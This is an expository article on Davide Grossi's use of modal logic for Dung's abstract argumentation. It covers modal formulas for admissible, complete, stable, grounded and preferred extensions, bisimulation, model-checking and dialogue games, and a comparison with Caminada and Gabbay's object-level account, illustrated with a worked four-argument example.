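# Davide Grossi's modal-logic view of abstract argumentation

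## Argument graphs, modal logic and Grossi's proposal

Abstract argumentation, a field between logic and artificial intelligence, studies which arguments a reasoner can accept together when some of them conflict. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung founded it in 1995. The field ignores what the arguments are about and treats each one as a point, described only by which arguments attack it and which ones it attacks. A set of arguments together with its attacks is an attack graph. Many papers call this an argumentation framework or Dung framework.

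In 2009 the logician Davide Grossi pointed out that modal logic, best known as the logic of necessity and possibility, was already a well-developed language for structures of this shape. Modal logic evaluates its formulas on Kripke frames, which are sets of points with arrows between them. In *Doing Argumentation Theory in Modal Logic*, Grossi (2009) proposed that an attack graph is a Kripke frame whose points are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. In the version Grossi settled on, each arrow means "is attacked by" and so runs from an argument to one of its attackers. Neither theory has to be encoded in the other. If the proposal is right, the proofs, algorithms and games that logicians have worked out for modal logic carry over to argumentation "essentially for free", as Grossi put it.

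### Dung's theory

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, starts from the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". Dung illustrates it with a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I argues that negotiations are blocked because A's government does not recognise I's government (argument i₁). A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either (argument a). These two arguments attack each other. I then adds that A's government is a terrorist government (argument i₂), which would excuse I's government for not recognising it. So i₂ attacks a, and if the exchange stops there, I has had the last word.

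The central notion is defence. A set S of arguments defends an argument x when, for every attacker of x, some member of S attacks that attacker. In the quarrel, i₂ defends i₁. An argument without attackers needs no help, so every set defends it, even the empty set. Dung's characteristic function F takes a set to all the arguments it defends:

F(S) = { x : for every y that attacks x, some z in S attacks y }

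The function F is monotone, meaning that a set defends every argument that its subsets defend. A fixpoint of F is a set S with F(S) = S, which means that S defends exactly its own members. The standard definitions can be stated briefly using F.

| Kind of set | Condition on S |
|---|---|
| Conflict-free | No member of S attacks a member of S |
| Admissible | S is conflict-free and defends all its members: S ⊆ F(S) |
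| Complete extension | S is admissible and contains everything it defends: S = F(S) |
| Grounded extension | S is the smallest complete extension, which is the least fixpoint of F |
| Preferred extension | S is a complete extension that no other complete extension properly contains |
| Stable extension | S is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside S |

An admissible set is a position that someone could hold in a debate without contradicting themselves and with a reply to every objection. A complete extension is the position of a more confident reasoner, who accepts every argument the position can defend. Dung associates the grounded extension with sceptical reasoners, who accept as little as possible, and preferred extensions with credulous ones, who accept as much as they can defend.

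Much of this depends on a result that Dung calls the Fundamental Lemma. If S is admissible and defends both x and x′, then adding x to S gives another admissible set, which still defends x′. The new set could fail to be admissible only if x and S conflict. If x attacks a member of S, then some member of S attacks x, because S defends its members. So whichever side attacks, S contains an attacker of x. But S also defends x, so some member of S attacks that attacker. S then contains a conflict, which is impossible because S is admissible. A reasoner can therefore add defended arguments to an admissible position one at a time without creating a conflict, and every admissible set lies inside some preferred extension.

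Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, until nothing changes gives the grounded extension. In the quarrel, F(∅) = {i₂}, because only i₂ has no attacker. Next, F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}, and applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {i₁, i₂}. The procedure always halts on a finite graph. Grossi and Gabbay's *When Are Two Arguments the Same?* also covers infinite graphs in which each argument has only finitely many attackers. The grounded extension is then the union of all the finite stages.

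Every attack graph has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. Every stable extension is also preferred, but some graphs have no stable extension. For example, if a graph consists of one argument attacking itself, its only conflict-free set is the empty set, which attacks nothing. Dung argued that the lack of a stable solution does not necessarily indicate a bug in the knowledge base, as many researchers at the time thought it did. He gave the example of three people, where the first loves the second, the second loves the third and the third loves the first. There is no stable way to pair them off, yet the description of their situation contains no mistake.

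Dung also proved that if a graph has no infinite chain in which each argument is attacked by the next, it has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. In a finite graph, the kinds of extension can therefore differ only if some attacks form a cycle.

Much of the theory's influence comes from its generality. Dung showed that Reiter's default logic and logic programming, two established ways of drawing provisional conclusions from incomplete information, are special forms of it. He also showed that stable extensions match the solutions von Neumann and Morgenstern had defined for cooperative games.

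### A worked example

Four arguments are enough to pull the definitions apart. Let a and b attack each other, let both attack c, and let c attack d:

a ⇄ b, a → c, b → c, c → d

The arguments could, for example, concern a suspect in a robbery at a London shop. One witness says the suspect was in Leeds at the time (a), and another says York (b). A payment with the suspect's card suggests that the suspect was in the shop (c), but either sighting would overturn that presumption. Argument d is that nothing places the suspect at the scene.

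What a set defends here depends only on whether it contains a and b. Adding c or d makes no difference, because c attacks only d, and d attacks nothing.

| Members of S among a and b | Arguments they attack | F(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | none | ∅ |
| a only | b, c | {a, d} |
| b only | a, c | {b, d} |
| both | a, b, c | {a, b, c, d} |

F therefore has four fixpoints: ∅, {a, d}, {b, d} and the whole graph. The whole graph is not conflict-free, so only the other three are complete extensions. The admissible sets are these three plus {a} and {b}. The set {a} is admissible but not complete because it defends d without containing it.

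The smallest complete extension is ∅, so the grounded extension is empty. Both {a, d} and {b, d} are preferred. They are also stable, because {a, d} attacks b and c, the only arguments outside it, and {b, d} attacks a and c.

A graph can have several extensions of one kind, so "accepted" needs a more exact meaning. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (Grossi and Modgil, 2018) gives the two usual definitions. Under a given semantics (a choice of one kind of extension), an argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension of that kind, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred semantics, a and b are only credulously accepted, c is accepted in neither sense, and d is accepted in both.

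Whichever witness is right, the presumption from the card payment fails and d stands, so sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics allows a kind of reasoning by cases. The grounded extension does not allow this, because its construction begins with arguments that have no attackers, and this graph has none. Dung had remarked that the intersection of all preferred extensions need not be the grounded extension, and here the intersection is {d} while the grounded extension is ∅. The set {d} is not even admissible, since the only attackers of c are a and b, which are not in the set.

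Grossi and Gabbay use the same graph with a fifth argument, e, which d attacks. They list {a, d} and {b, d} among the complete extensions but omit the empty set, although it satisfies Dung's definition and they name it as the grounded extension.

### Points, arrows and labels

A formula of modal logic is true or false at a point. In the traditional reading, the points are possible situations, and arrows lead from each situation to those that are possible relative to it. "Necessarily φ", written □φ, is true at a point if every arrow from that point leads to a point where φ is true. "Possibly φ", written ◇φ, is true if at least one arrow does. The mathematics does not depend on this reading, and computer scientists routinely take the points to be states of a program and the arrows to be its steps.

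A Kripke frame has only points and arrows. A Kripke model adds labels to the frame. Each basic symbol p, q and so on names a set of points, and p is true at exactly the points in its set. Connectives such as "and" and "not" build names for further sets. On an attack graph the labels name sets of arguments, so "p is true at a" means that a belongs to the set p. Modal logic suits Dung's theory so well because the theory is about sets of arguments. Argumentation theorists had already been labelling each argument as in, out or undecided. Grossi (2010), in *On the logic of argumentation theory*, observes that such a labelling is a Kripke model with three symbols, provided that every argument carries exactly one of them.

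With arrows running from arguments to their attackers, the operators read as follows:

- ◇φ: some attacker of this argument is such that φ.
- □φ: every attacker of this argument is such that φ.
- Uφ: every argument in the graph is such that φ.

At an argument with no attackers, □φ is true whatever φ may be, and ◇φ is false.

In the four-argument graph, let p name the set {a, d}. Then ◇p is true at b and c, because a attacks both. □p is true only at b, whose only attacker is a. It is false at c because b also attacks c. The operator U does not depend on the arrows, so a formula that begins with U has the same value at every point. Up is false here because b and c are not in {a, d}. If ⊤ stands for a formula that is true everywhere, U◇⊤ means that every argument has an attacker. This is true in this graph, which is why the grounded extension is empty.

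Combining the two operators that follow arrows gives □◇p, which is true at an argument when every attacker of that argument has an attacker in p. This is almost word for word Dung's definition of defence. In the example, □◇p is true only at a and d, which agrees with F({a, d}) = {a, d}. Grossi uses this observation to write modal formulas for most of Dung's extensions.

The 2009 report begins with two pairs of operators, one following the attacks forwards and the other following them back. Halfway through, Grossi drops the forward pair, because he can state all the notions he wants by looking from an argument to its attackers. He also adds U, because whether a set is conflict-free depends on the whole graph, while □ and ◇ reach only one step from the current argument. U lets him write such a fact as a formula, to which the logic's own rules of proof apply. Without it, he could state the fact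 only from outside the language, by saying that a certain formula is true at every point of the model. The 2010 paper uses the smaller language from the start.

### Grossi and the sequence of papers

Grossi held postdoctoral posts in Luxembourg and at Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation before moving to Liverpool, according to an author biography at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. He began the modal work in Amsterdam. He later moved to Groningen, and the University of Groningen's staff page *D. (Davide) Grossi, Prof*, last changed in March 2024, also lists him as an associate professor at the University of Amsterdam. Argumentation is one of his several interests, and the publication list on the University of Amsterdam's *Dr. D. (Davide) Grossi* has more recent papers on voting and collective decisions than on attack graphs.

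The main papers on argumentation, in order:

- 2009, Amsterdam report. The first statement of the idea, dated June 2009; Grossi issued a revised text in December 2010.
- 2010, AAMAS (a conference on autonomous agents). Grossi condenses the report to eight pages, with the checking of argumentation systems and the design of debate protocols for software agents as the intended uses. The table of Dung's definitions omits conflict-freeness from "admissible", though the modal formula for admissibility includes it.
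- 2010, ArgMAS (a workshop on argumentation in multi-agent systems). *Argumentation theory in the view of modal logic*, an introductory account that appeared in print in 2011.
- 2011, LORI (a workshop on logic and rationality). Grossi (2011), in *An Application of Model Checking Games to Abstract Argumentation*, moves to a second-order modal logic, which can also say "for some set of arguments" and "for every set of arguments".
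- 2012, with Wiebe van der Hoek. Grossi and van der Hoek (2012), in *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, study uncertainty in the game for the grounded extension, which they chose because that extension is unique and its game is the oldest and best understood.
- 2012, KR (a conference on knowledge representation). *Fixpoints and iterated updates in abstract argumentation*, on the fixpoints behind Dung's definitions.
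- 2013, the journal *Synthese*. *Abstract argument games via modal logic* (2013) develops the second-order approach and derives games for sceptical acceptance from it.
- 2014, with Dov Gabbay. A theory of when two arguments, possibly in different graphs, play the same role.
- 2018, with Sanjay Modgil. Grossi and Modgil refine Dung's notions by counting attackers and defenders, so that some accepted arguments rank above others. An earlier version dates from 2015, and Grossi did most of the work at Liverpool.
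- 2019, with Simon Rey. Grossi and Rey (2019), in *Credulous Acceptability, Poison Games and Modal Logic*, build a modal logic around a game in which one player "poisons" points of a graph so that the other can no longer move to them.

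## Grossi's case: the semantics written as modal formulas

In the 2010 conference paper, Grossi writes five of Dung's notions as formulas. The letters φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and so for any sets of arguments the language can name.

| Notion | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| φ is acceptable with respect to ψ | U(φ → □◇ψ) | ψ attacks every attacker of every member of φ |
| φ is conflict-free | U(φ → □¬φ) | No member of φ has an attacker in φ |
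| φ is admissible | U(φ → (□¬φ ∧ □◇φ)) | No member of φ has an attacker in φ, and φ attacks every attacker of its members |
| φ is complete | U((φ → □¬φ) ∧ (φ ↔ □◇φ)) | φ is conflict-free, and its members are exactly the arguments it defends |
| φ is stable | U(φ ↔ □¬φ) | The members of φ are exactly the arguments with no attacker in φ |

In the formula for stable sets, the left-to-right direction of the ↔ means that φ is conflict-free. The right-to-left direction means that any argument with no attacker in φ belongs to φ, so φ attacks every argument outside it.

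In the four-argument graph of the previous section (a ⇄ b, a → c, b → c, c → d), let p name {a, d}. The formula Stable(p) is true if p and □¬p have the same value at every argument:

| Argument | Its attackers | □¬p | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | true | true |
| b | a | false | false |
| c | a, b | false | false |
| d | c | true | true |

The last two columns agree, so {a, d} is stable. If p names {a} instead, □¬p is still true at d but p is false there, so {a} is not stable, although it is admissible.

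The labels "in", "out" and "undecided" can be written in the same language. In a complete labelling, every argument has exactly one label. An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when some attacker is in. The formula for these last two conditions is U((in ↔ □out) ∧ (out ↔ ◇in)). Substituting "◇in" for "out" in the first half gives in ↔ □◇in, so the arguments labelled "in" form a complete extension.

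### Defence as a modal operator

These formulas are correct because □◇ computes the characteristic function F. If S is the set of arguments at which φ is true, then □◇φ is true at x exactly when every attacker of x has an attacker in S. This is Dung's definition of S defending x, which is the condition for x ∈ F(S).

If φ → □◇φ is true everywhere, then S ⊆ F(S), and if φ ↔ □◇φ is true everywhere, then S = F(S). These are the conditions on F in Dung's definitions of admissible sets and complete extensions.

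Grossi and Gabbay observe that defence is one operation applied twice. The formula ¬◇φ names the arguments that φ does not attack, and □◇φ is equivalent to ¬◇¬◇φ. This gives a short proof that stable sets are complete. A set is stable when φ ↔ ¬◇φ is true everywhere (□¬φ and ¬◇φ are equivalent). Replacing φ on the right-hand side with ¬◇φ gives φ ↔ ¬◇¬◇φ, which is φ ↔ □◇φ.

### Dung's lemma as a theorem of the logic

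Dung's Fundamental Lemma, which lets a reasoner add defended arguments to an admissible set, becomes a single formula:

Adm(φ) ∧ Acc(ψ ∨ ξ, φ) → Adm(φ ∨ ψ) ∧ Acc(ξ, φ ∨ ψ)

If φ is admissible and defends everything in ψ and ξ, then φ and ψ together form an admissible set, which still defends ξ. This is slightly more general than Dung's version, which adds one argument at a time. (The explanation printed under the formula in the conference paper has ψ ∨ ξ as the admissible set, which is a slip.)

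Grossi derives the formula in 39 lines in an appendix to the longer report. The derivation relies on one rule of modal logic: if α → β is true at every argument, then so are □α → □β and ◇α → ◇β. The hard part is to show that the enlarged set has no internal conflict:

1. Since φ is conflict-free, ◇φ → ¬φ. Since φ defends both itself and ψ, (φ ∨ ψ) → □◇φ.
2. Putting □ in front of both sides of ◇φ → ¬φ gives □◇φ → □¬φ. In other words, φ attacks nothing that it defends.
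3. Hence (φ ∨ ψ) → □¬φ, or, turned round, ◇φ → ¬(φ ∨ ψ).
4. Putting □ in front again gives □◇φ → □¬(φ ∨ ψ).
5. With the second formula of step 1, this gives (φ ∨ ψ) → □¬(φ ∨ ψ), so the enlarged set is conflict-free.

Since ◇φ → ◇(φ ∨ ψ) is valid, □◇φ → □◇(φ ∨ ψ) is also valid. The larger set φ ∨ ψ therefore defends every argument that φ defends.

The logic with □ and U is complete for attack graphs, which means that its rules prove every formula that is true in all of them. Any general law that the language can express therefore has a derivation like the one for Dung's lemma. Modal logic contributes this guarantee rather than a valuable new proof of the lemma, which needs only a few lines of ordinary reasoning. A computer can also decide whether a proposed law is a theorem, but the problem is EXP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

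Checking one set in one graph takes much less computation. An algorithm can start with the shortest parts of the formula and mark the arguments at which each part is true. A part that begins with □ or ◇ takes one pass over the attacks. Grossi draws on a known result that the whole check takes polynomial time for all five notions. But the algorithm has to be given the set. Grossi and Rey later pointed out that the earlier work left open whether a modal language could express the existence of a suitable set without resorting to second-order modal logic.

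### The grounded extension and the operator μ

The grounded extension is the least fixpoint of F, and the five formulas have no way to say "least". The mu-calculus adds an operator for this. If φ(p) is a formula containing the letter p, then μp.φ(p) names the smallest set p that is equal to φ(p). Such a set might not exist for an arbitrary formula, so p may occur only under an even number of negations. This ensures that φ(p) never shrinks when p grows, and a theorem of Knaster and Tarski then guarantees a least fixpoint. Since □◇p meets the condition, the grounded extension is

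μp.□◇p

By the definition of μ, an argument satisfies this formula if it belongs to every set that contains all the arguments that set defends. The formula has no free letters, so its value depends only on the graph, not on any labelling of it.

Each round of applying F, starting from the empty set, now corresponds to a formula. Suppose that x attacks y and y attacks z:

| Step | Formula | Set |
|---|---|---|
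| Start | ⊥ (true nowhere) | ∅ |
| 1 | □◇⊥ | {x} |
| 2 | □◇□◇⊥ | {x, z} |
| 3 | □◇□◇□◇⊥ | {x, z} |

Step 1 adds the argument x because it has no attackers. Step 2 adds z because x attacks z's only attacker. Step 3 changes nothing, so {x, z} is the grounded extension.

For this graph, □◇□◇⊥ is enough, so μ is not needed. But longer chains need more repetitions of □◇, so no fixed number works for all finite graphs. No fixed number works even for a single infinite graph made up of separate chains of every finite length. When every argument has finitely many attackers, Grossi and Gabbay write the union of the stages by joining ⊥, □◇⊥, □◇□◇⊥ and so on with "or". The result is infinitely long, so it is not a formula of ordinary modal logic.

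If an argument can have infinitely many attackers, even the infinite list can miss an argument that should be included. Suppose w has attackers y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and the only attacker of each yₙ is an argument zₙ that first comes in at step n. No finite step includes every zₙ, so w never comes in at a finite step. It comes in only when we apply □◇ once more, to the union of all the finite steps. The formula μp.□◇p covers this case without change.

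The conflict-freeness of the grounded extension should also be a theorem of the mu-calculus, but both the conference paper and the longer report misprint the formula as Grounded → ¬□Grounded, which is false at any argument without attackers. The correct formula is Grounded → ¬◇Grounded, which means that no member of the grounded extension has an attacker in it.

The time needed to check a mu-calculus formula depends on its alternation depth, which measures how often nested least and greatest fixpoints alternate. Checking a formula of size m and depth d on a model of size n takes time O(m·nᵈ⁺¹). The grounded formula has only one fixpoint, so Grossi counts its depth as 0. Checking it therefore takes time O(m·n), which is linear in the size of the graph because the formula is fixed.

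### When two arguments are the same

Modal logic also has a standard test of whether two points in different models play the same role. Abstract argumentation had few ways to compare arguments like this, because it ignores their content, and requiring two graphs to have exactly the same shape is too strict. Grossi motivates the question with the legal principle of stare decisis, under which judges should rule the same way on cases that are substantially the same.

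The test is total bisimulation. It is a matching between the arguments of two labelled graphs that meets four conditions:

- Matched arguments have the same labels.
- If a matches a′ and b attacks a, then some b′ that matches b attacks a′.
- If a matches a′ and b′ attacks a′, then some b that matches b′ attacks a.
- Every argument in either graph has at least one match.

(Both of Grossi's early papers misprint the third condition; the later paper with Gabbay has it right.)

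In Grossi's example, two arguments for a defendant's guilt, a and b, attack an argument for innocence, c. In another trial, a single argument for guilt, x, attacks an argument for innocence, y. We can match c with y, and both a and b with x. Matched arguments have the same labels, each attacker of c matches an attacker of y, and the attacker of y matches an attacker of c. The two cases therefore count as the same, despite the different number of arguments for guilt. Anyone who thinks a second independent accusation should matter needs a language that can express how many attackers an argument has.

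Grossi also describes the test as a game. One player, Spoiler, picks an argument in one graph, and a second player, Duplicator, has to answer with a matching argument in the other. The players resemble opposing lawyers, with Spoiler arguing that a new case differs from an old one.

By the preservation theorem, if a total bisimulation matches a with a′, then φ is admissible and contains a in the first graph if and only if φ is admissible and contains a′ in the second. The same is true for "conflict-free", "complete" and "stable". Also, a belongs to the grounded extension of the first graph if and only if a′ belongs to that of the second. In both cases of the legal example, the arguments labelled "guilty" form a stable set that is also the grounded extension.

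The theorem follows directly from two known facts. Total bisimulation preserves every formula built with □ and U, and bisimulation preserves every formula of the mu-calculus. The fourth condition is necessary because of U. Suppose the second trial also contained an unrelated argument that attacks itself and has the label "innocent". Then c and y would still match, but the set named "innocent" would be conflict-free in the first graph and not in the second.

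Grossi and Gabbay later defined equivalence between arguments using a game for the grounded extension, in which a proponent and an opponent take turns attacking the last argument played. Two arguments are equivalent if a player who can force a win from either one within some number of moves can also do so from the other within the same number. They proved that two arguments are equivalent exactly when they enter at the same step as F is applied repeatedly starting from the empty set, and leave at the same step starting from the set of all arguments. They also proved that bisimilar arguments are always equivalent in this sense.

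### The rival account: one letter for each argument

Caminada and Gabbay also used modal logic in *A Logical Account of Formal Argumentation* (2009), published the same year as Grossi's first report. One of several approaches they considered was close to Grossi's, with arguments as points and labels as letters, but they wrote that "there is still not much we can do with it", because it gave them no direct way to talk about most kinds of extension. In their main alternative, each letter stands for an argument instead of a label, and the graph becomes a set of formulas, which can be joined into one long formula. The extensions are the models of those formulas.

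The logic comes from the study of provability. Its models are chains of three points, and each point has arrows to all later ones. These points are not arguments. They exist only so that a letter can have three possible patterns of truth:

| Status of the argument | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | true | true | true |
| Out | false | false | false |
| Undecided | true | false | true |

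Write Lφ for "φ is true at some later point". (The paper uses ◇, which here has nothing to do with attackers.) An argument without attackers gets a formula that makes its letter true at all three points. Every other argument gets an equivalence, which has to be true at points 1 and 2: the argument's letter is true exactly when each of its attackers is false at some later point. The four-argument graph becomes:

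- a ↔ L¬b
- b ↔ L¬a
- c ↔ (L¬a ∧ L¬b)
- d ↔ L¬c

If a is in, its letter is never false, so b and c must be out, and then d must be in. Likewise, if b is in, a and c must be out and d must be in. In the only other model, all four arguments are undecided. There, L¬b is true at point 1 because b is false at point 2, and L¬b is false at point 2 because b is true at point 3, as a requires. The three models correspond to the three complete extensions, {a, d}, {b, d} and ∅.

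Caminada and Gabbay proved that this correspondence is one-to-one for every finite graph. An argument therefore belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the formulas entail that it is in. In the example, the formulas don't entail this for any of the four arguments, so the grounded extension is empty.

| | Grossi | Caminada and Gabbay |
|---|---|---|
| An argument | A point | A letter |
| An attack | An arrow | Part of a formula |
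| A letter | A set of arguments | One argument |
| A complete extension | A set that satisfies a formula | A model of the graph's formulas |
| The grounded extension | μp.□◇p | Whatever the graph's formulas entail to be in |

Caminada and Gabbay call Grossi's approach "metalevel", meaning that it uses a logic to talk about the graph from outside, and call their own "object level". Dov Gabbay returned to the distinction in *The Attack as Strong Negation, Part I* (Gabbay and Gabbay 2015), which describes Grossi's work as "also meta-level", with modal logic as the language of description. The paper offers a simpler object-level translation of "x attacks y" as x → Ny, where N is a strong form of negation.

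They object that meta-level accounts record that x attacks y without giving the attack any meaning. If x and y are formulas of some logic, x → Ny is a formula too, and its meaning follows from the rules for N. An arrow in a Kripke frame has no such meaning until someone supplies one. The object-level translation also makes Dung's theory easy to extend. For example, if several arguments defeat x only in combination, one formula with "and" on its left-hand side expresses this. The objection about meaning has little force for Dung's theory itself, because Dung deliberately left out the content of arguments.

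The object-level approach also has drawbacks, and Gabbay and Gabbay describe several. The formula for an argument has to list its attackers, so each argument can have only finitely many. The translation can also produce logically equivalent sets of formulas for different graphs. This happens with three graphs in which x attacks y. In the first, z has no attacks to or from it; in the second, y attacks z; in the third, y and z attack each other. In all three, x and z are in and y is out. Grossi's language can distinguish these graphs. For example, □⊥ ("this argument has no attackers") is true at z only in the first. The object-level translation also makes it hard to express that x does *not* attack y, because x → Ny is true whenever x is false. In Grossi's language, U(q → □¬p) means that nothing in p attacks anything in q.

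The Fundamental Lemma, a law about all graphs, is a single theorem in Grossi's account. The object-level account gives each graph its own formulas, so any law about all graphs is a fact about the translation, not a theorem inside the logic.

The object-level account is better for asking whether a suitable extension exists. An argument belongs to some complete extension exactly when some model of the graph's formulas makes the argument "in", so the extension does not have to be named beforehand, whereas Grossi's formulas test a set that already has a name. Preferred extensions are difficult for both accounts because a preferred extension has to be compared with all the other complete extensions. For this comparison, Caminada and Gabbay needed an extra operator that moves from one model to another.

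## Preferred extensions and argument games: where a stronger logic is needed

Grossi's formulas test sets of arguments that already have names, and each test takes polynomial time. Often, though, we need to find out whether a suitable set exists at all. A graph with 100 arguments has 2¹⁰⁰ sets, more than 10³⁰, which is too many to try one by one. Deciding whether an argument belongs to some stable extension is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. The games that logicians use differ from those of argumentation theorists in the same way, since the former test a given set and the latter search for one.

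### The model-checking game

In a model-checking game, a verifier (often called ∃ve) tries to show that a formula is true at a point, and a falsifier (∀dam) tries to refute it. Grossi extends the usual game for modal logic to cover the operator U. A position consists of a formula and an argument x. The players first rewrite the formula so that ¬ stands only in front of single letters. Its form then determines who moves.

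| Formula | Who moves | What they choose |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∨ ψ | Verifier | φ or ψ |
| φ ∧ ψ | Falsifier | φ or ψ |
| ◇φ | Verifier | An attacker of x, where play continues with φ |
| □φ | Falsifier | An attacker of x, where play continues with φ |
| Uφ | Falsifier | Any argument in the graph, where play continues with φ |
| p or ¬p | Nobody | The verifier wins if the formula is true at x, and otherwise the falsifier wins |

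A player who has to move but cannot loses. For example, the falsifier loses at □φ if the current argument has no attackers, since □φ is true there. (A sentence under Grossi's table assigns □ to the verifier, but the table correctly assigns it to the falsifier.) Every move shortens the formula, so the game always ends. Grossi proves that the verifier has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true at the starting argument.

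Take the four-argument graph again (a ⇄ b, a → c, b → c, c → d), and let p name {a}. Written out for the game, Stable(p) is

U((¬p ∨ □¬p) ∧ (p ∨ ◇p))

The falsifier picks d and then the half p ∨ ◇p. Since d is not in {a}, the verifier cannot win with p and must choose ◇p and move to c, the only attacker of d. But c is not in {a} either, so the falsifier wins. If p names {a, d} instead, the verifier can win p ∨ ◇p at every argument, by choosing p at a and d and moving to a from b and c. The verifier can also win the other half, since {a, d} has no internal attacks.

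To get a game for admissible or complete sets, the players only have to change the formula. Grossi works through the stable case in detail because argumentation theorists had long lacked a game for it. To see why this case is awkward, suppose we add an unrelated argument s that attacks itself. The graph then has no stable extension, because nothing but s attacks s. A debate about d in which each move has to attack the previous one would never reach s, but in the model-checking game, U lets the falsifier jump straight to it.

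### Why dialogue games are harder

Argumentation theorists usually work with dialogue games, in which a proponent defends an argument against an opponent's attacks. These games look much like the model-checking games above, but the problems they solve can be NP-complete rather than polynomial. Grossi asks what explains this difference.

Players in a model-checking game start with a labelled graph, so they already know which set p names, whereas players in a dialogue game start with only the graph. The proponent in a dialogue game must therefore show that some labelling would make the formula true, which requires finding the set as well as defending it. The grounded extension is an exception, because its formula does not depend on the labelling.

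Grossi concludes that model-checking games solve an easier task than dialogue games. He does not regard this as a limit of the logical approach, because deciding whether a labelling exists is also a model-checking problem, in monadic second-order logic. This logic quantifies over sets of points ("for some set", "for every set") as well as single points. A model-checking game for it, or for a suitable part of it, would cover dialogue games too.

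### Preferred extensions and the missing formula

Preferred extensions need quantification over sets even when p already names the set, because of the comparison with all other complete extensions. Grossi's conference paper gives a second-order formula for this, which in the notation used here is

p ∧ Complete(p) ∧ ∀q((q ∧ Complete(q)) → U(q → p))

The last part requires every complete extension that contains the current argument to lie inside p. That makes p the largest such extension, whereas a preferred extension only has to be maximal. In the four-argument graph, {a, d} is preferred, but the formula is false at d when p names it. This is because {b, d} is also a complete extension containing d and does not lie inside {a, d}. Grossi's report of December 2010 corrects the last part to "no complete extension properly contains p", which gives the right answer.

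In both texts, Grossi then states a theorem that total bisimulation, the matching between labelled graphs from the previous section, preserves the property of being a preferred extension. If so, an ordinary modal formula might be able to express that property. The mu-calculus can express exactly those properties definable in monadic second-order logic that bisimulation preserves, so Grossi expected the mu-calculus with U to be able to express "preferred". He writes in both texts that the formula "still defies us", and in the longer one he puts it first on the list of future work.

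The theorem is false, as two small graphs show. Each contains an argument d that has no attackers and attacks nothing, and p names {d} in both.

| | Graph 1 | Graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Other arguments | s, which attacks itself | a and b, which attack each other |
| Complete extensions | {d} | {d}, {a, d}, {b, d} |
| Is {d} preferred? | Yes | No |

We can match d with d, and s with both a and b. Matched arguments have the same labels. The attacker of s is s, which matches the attackers of a and b. The matching covers every argument in both graphs, so it is a total bisimulation. Every formula of the mu-calculus with U therefore has the same value at d in both graphs. But {d} is preferred only in the first graph, so no such formula can express "preferred" under either version of the definition.

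The proof sketch wrongly treats the set q as a label that both graphs share. A total bisimulation only has to respect the existing labels, here just p, and not a set that a quantifier picks out later. In Graph 2, q can be {a, d}, which contains a but not b. Since a and b both match s, Graph 1 has no corresponding set. Grossi and Rey later listed admissible, complete, stable and grounded sets as notions that total bisimulation preserves, and left out preferred sets.

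The same method shows that no formula in this logic can express acceptance. Suppose we replace a and b in the four-argument graph with a single self-attacking argument s, so that s attacks c and c attacks d. The two graphs are totally bisimilar without any labels. In the original graph, d belongs to both preferred extensions. In the new graph, the only preferred extension is empty, so d is neither credulously nor sceptically accepted.

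One solution is to name individual arguments. Hybrid logics have letters called nominals, each true at exactly one point. If i is a nominal, i ∧ ◇i is true at an argument exactly when i names it and it attacks itself. Self-attack is the difference between s and the pair a, b. Gratie, Florea and Meyer (2012) applied a hybrid mu-calculus to argumentation in *Full Hybrid μ-Calculus, Its Bisimulation Invariance and Application to Argumentation*. Grossi instead added quantifiers over sets to the modal language.

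### Letting the players choose sets

In second-order modal logic, ∃pφ is true at an argument if φ is true there for some choice of the set that p names, and ∀pφ is true if φ is true there for every choice. Credulous acceptance under stable semantics becomes ∃p(p ∧ Stable(p)), and sceptical acceptance becomes ∀p(Stable(p) → p). The model-checking game needs only two new rules, which let the verifier choose a set at ∃p and the falsifier choose one at ∀p.

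"Preferred" now has a formula as well:

Pref(p) = Adm(p) ∧ ∀q((Adm(q) ∧ U(p → q)) → U(q → p))

Pref(p) holds when p is admissible and no admissible set properly contains it. Comparing p with admissible sets is enough because, by Dung's Fundamental Lemma, a maximal admissible set already contains every argument it defends. An argument is sceptically accepted under preferred semantics when it satisfies ∀p(Pref(p) → p).

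*Abstract argument games via modal logic* turns the model-checking game for sceptical preferred acceptance into a shorter dialogue by leaving out moves that are bound to lose.

1. The opponent names a set X that does not contain x, and in effect claims that X is a preferred extension.
2. The proponent names either an attacker of some member of X or a set Y that properly contains X.
3. If the proponent names an attacker that belongs to X, the proponent wins, because X has an internal conflict. If the attacker lies outside X, the opponent has to name a member of X that attacks it. The opponent wins if there is one and loses if not.
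4. If the proponent names a set Y, the roles change. The opponent has to name an attacker of some member of Y, and loses if there is none. If that attacker belongs to Y, the opponent wins. Otherwise the proponent has to name a member of Y that attacks it, and wins if there is one.

The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when x belongs to every preferred extension. In the four-argument graph, the opponent can open against d with any of the eight sets that leave d out, and the proponent can beat all of them:

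| Opponent's X | Proponent's reply | Why it wins |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ or {a} | The set {a, d} | Its only outside attackers are b and c, and a attacks both |
| {b} | The set {b, d} | Its only outside attackers are a and c, and b attacks both |
| {c} | The argument a | a attacks c, and c does not attack a |
| {a, b} | The argument a | a is in X and attacks b |
| {a, c} or {a, b, c} | The argument a | a is in X and attacks c |
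| {b, c} | The argument b | b is in X and attacks c |

So d is sceptically accepted. If the proponent defends a instead, the opponent wins with {b, d}. The set's attackers are a and c, and b attacks both. Adding any other argument to the set creates a conflict.

The same method works for any notion that the logic can express. The paper's other example is semi-stable semantics, which compares sets by their range, meaning the arguments in a set and those it attacks. The range of p is p ∨ ◇p, so the formula for "preferred" only has to be changed to compare the ranges of p and q instead of the sets themselves. In the dialogue, the proponent then looks for a set with a larger range.

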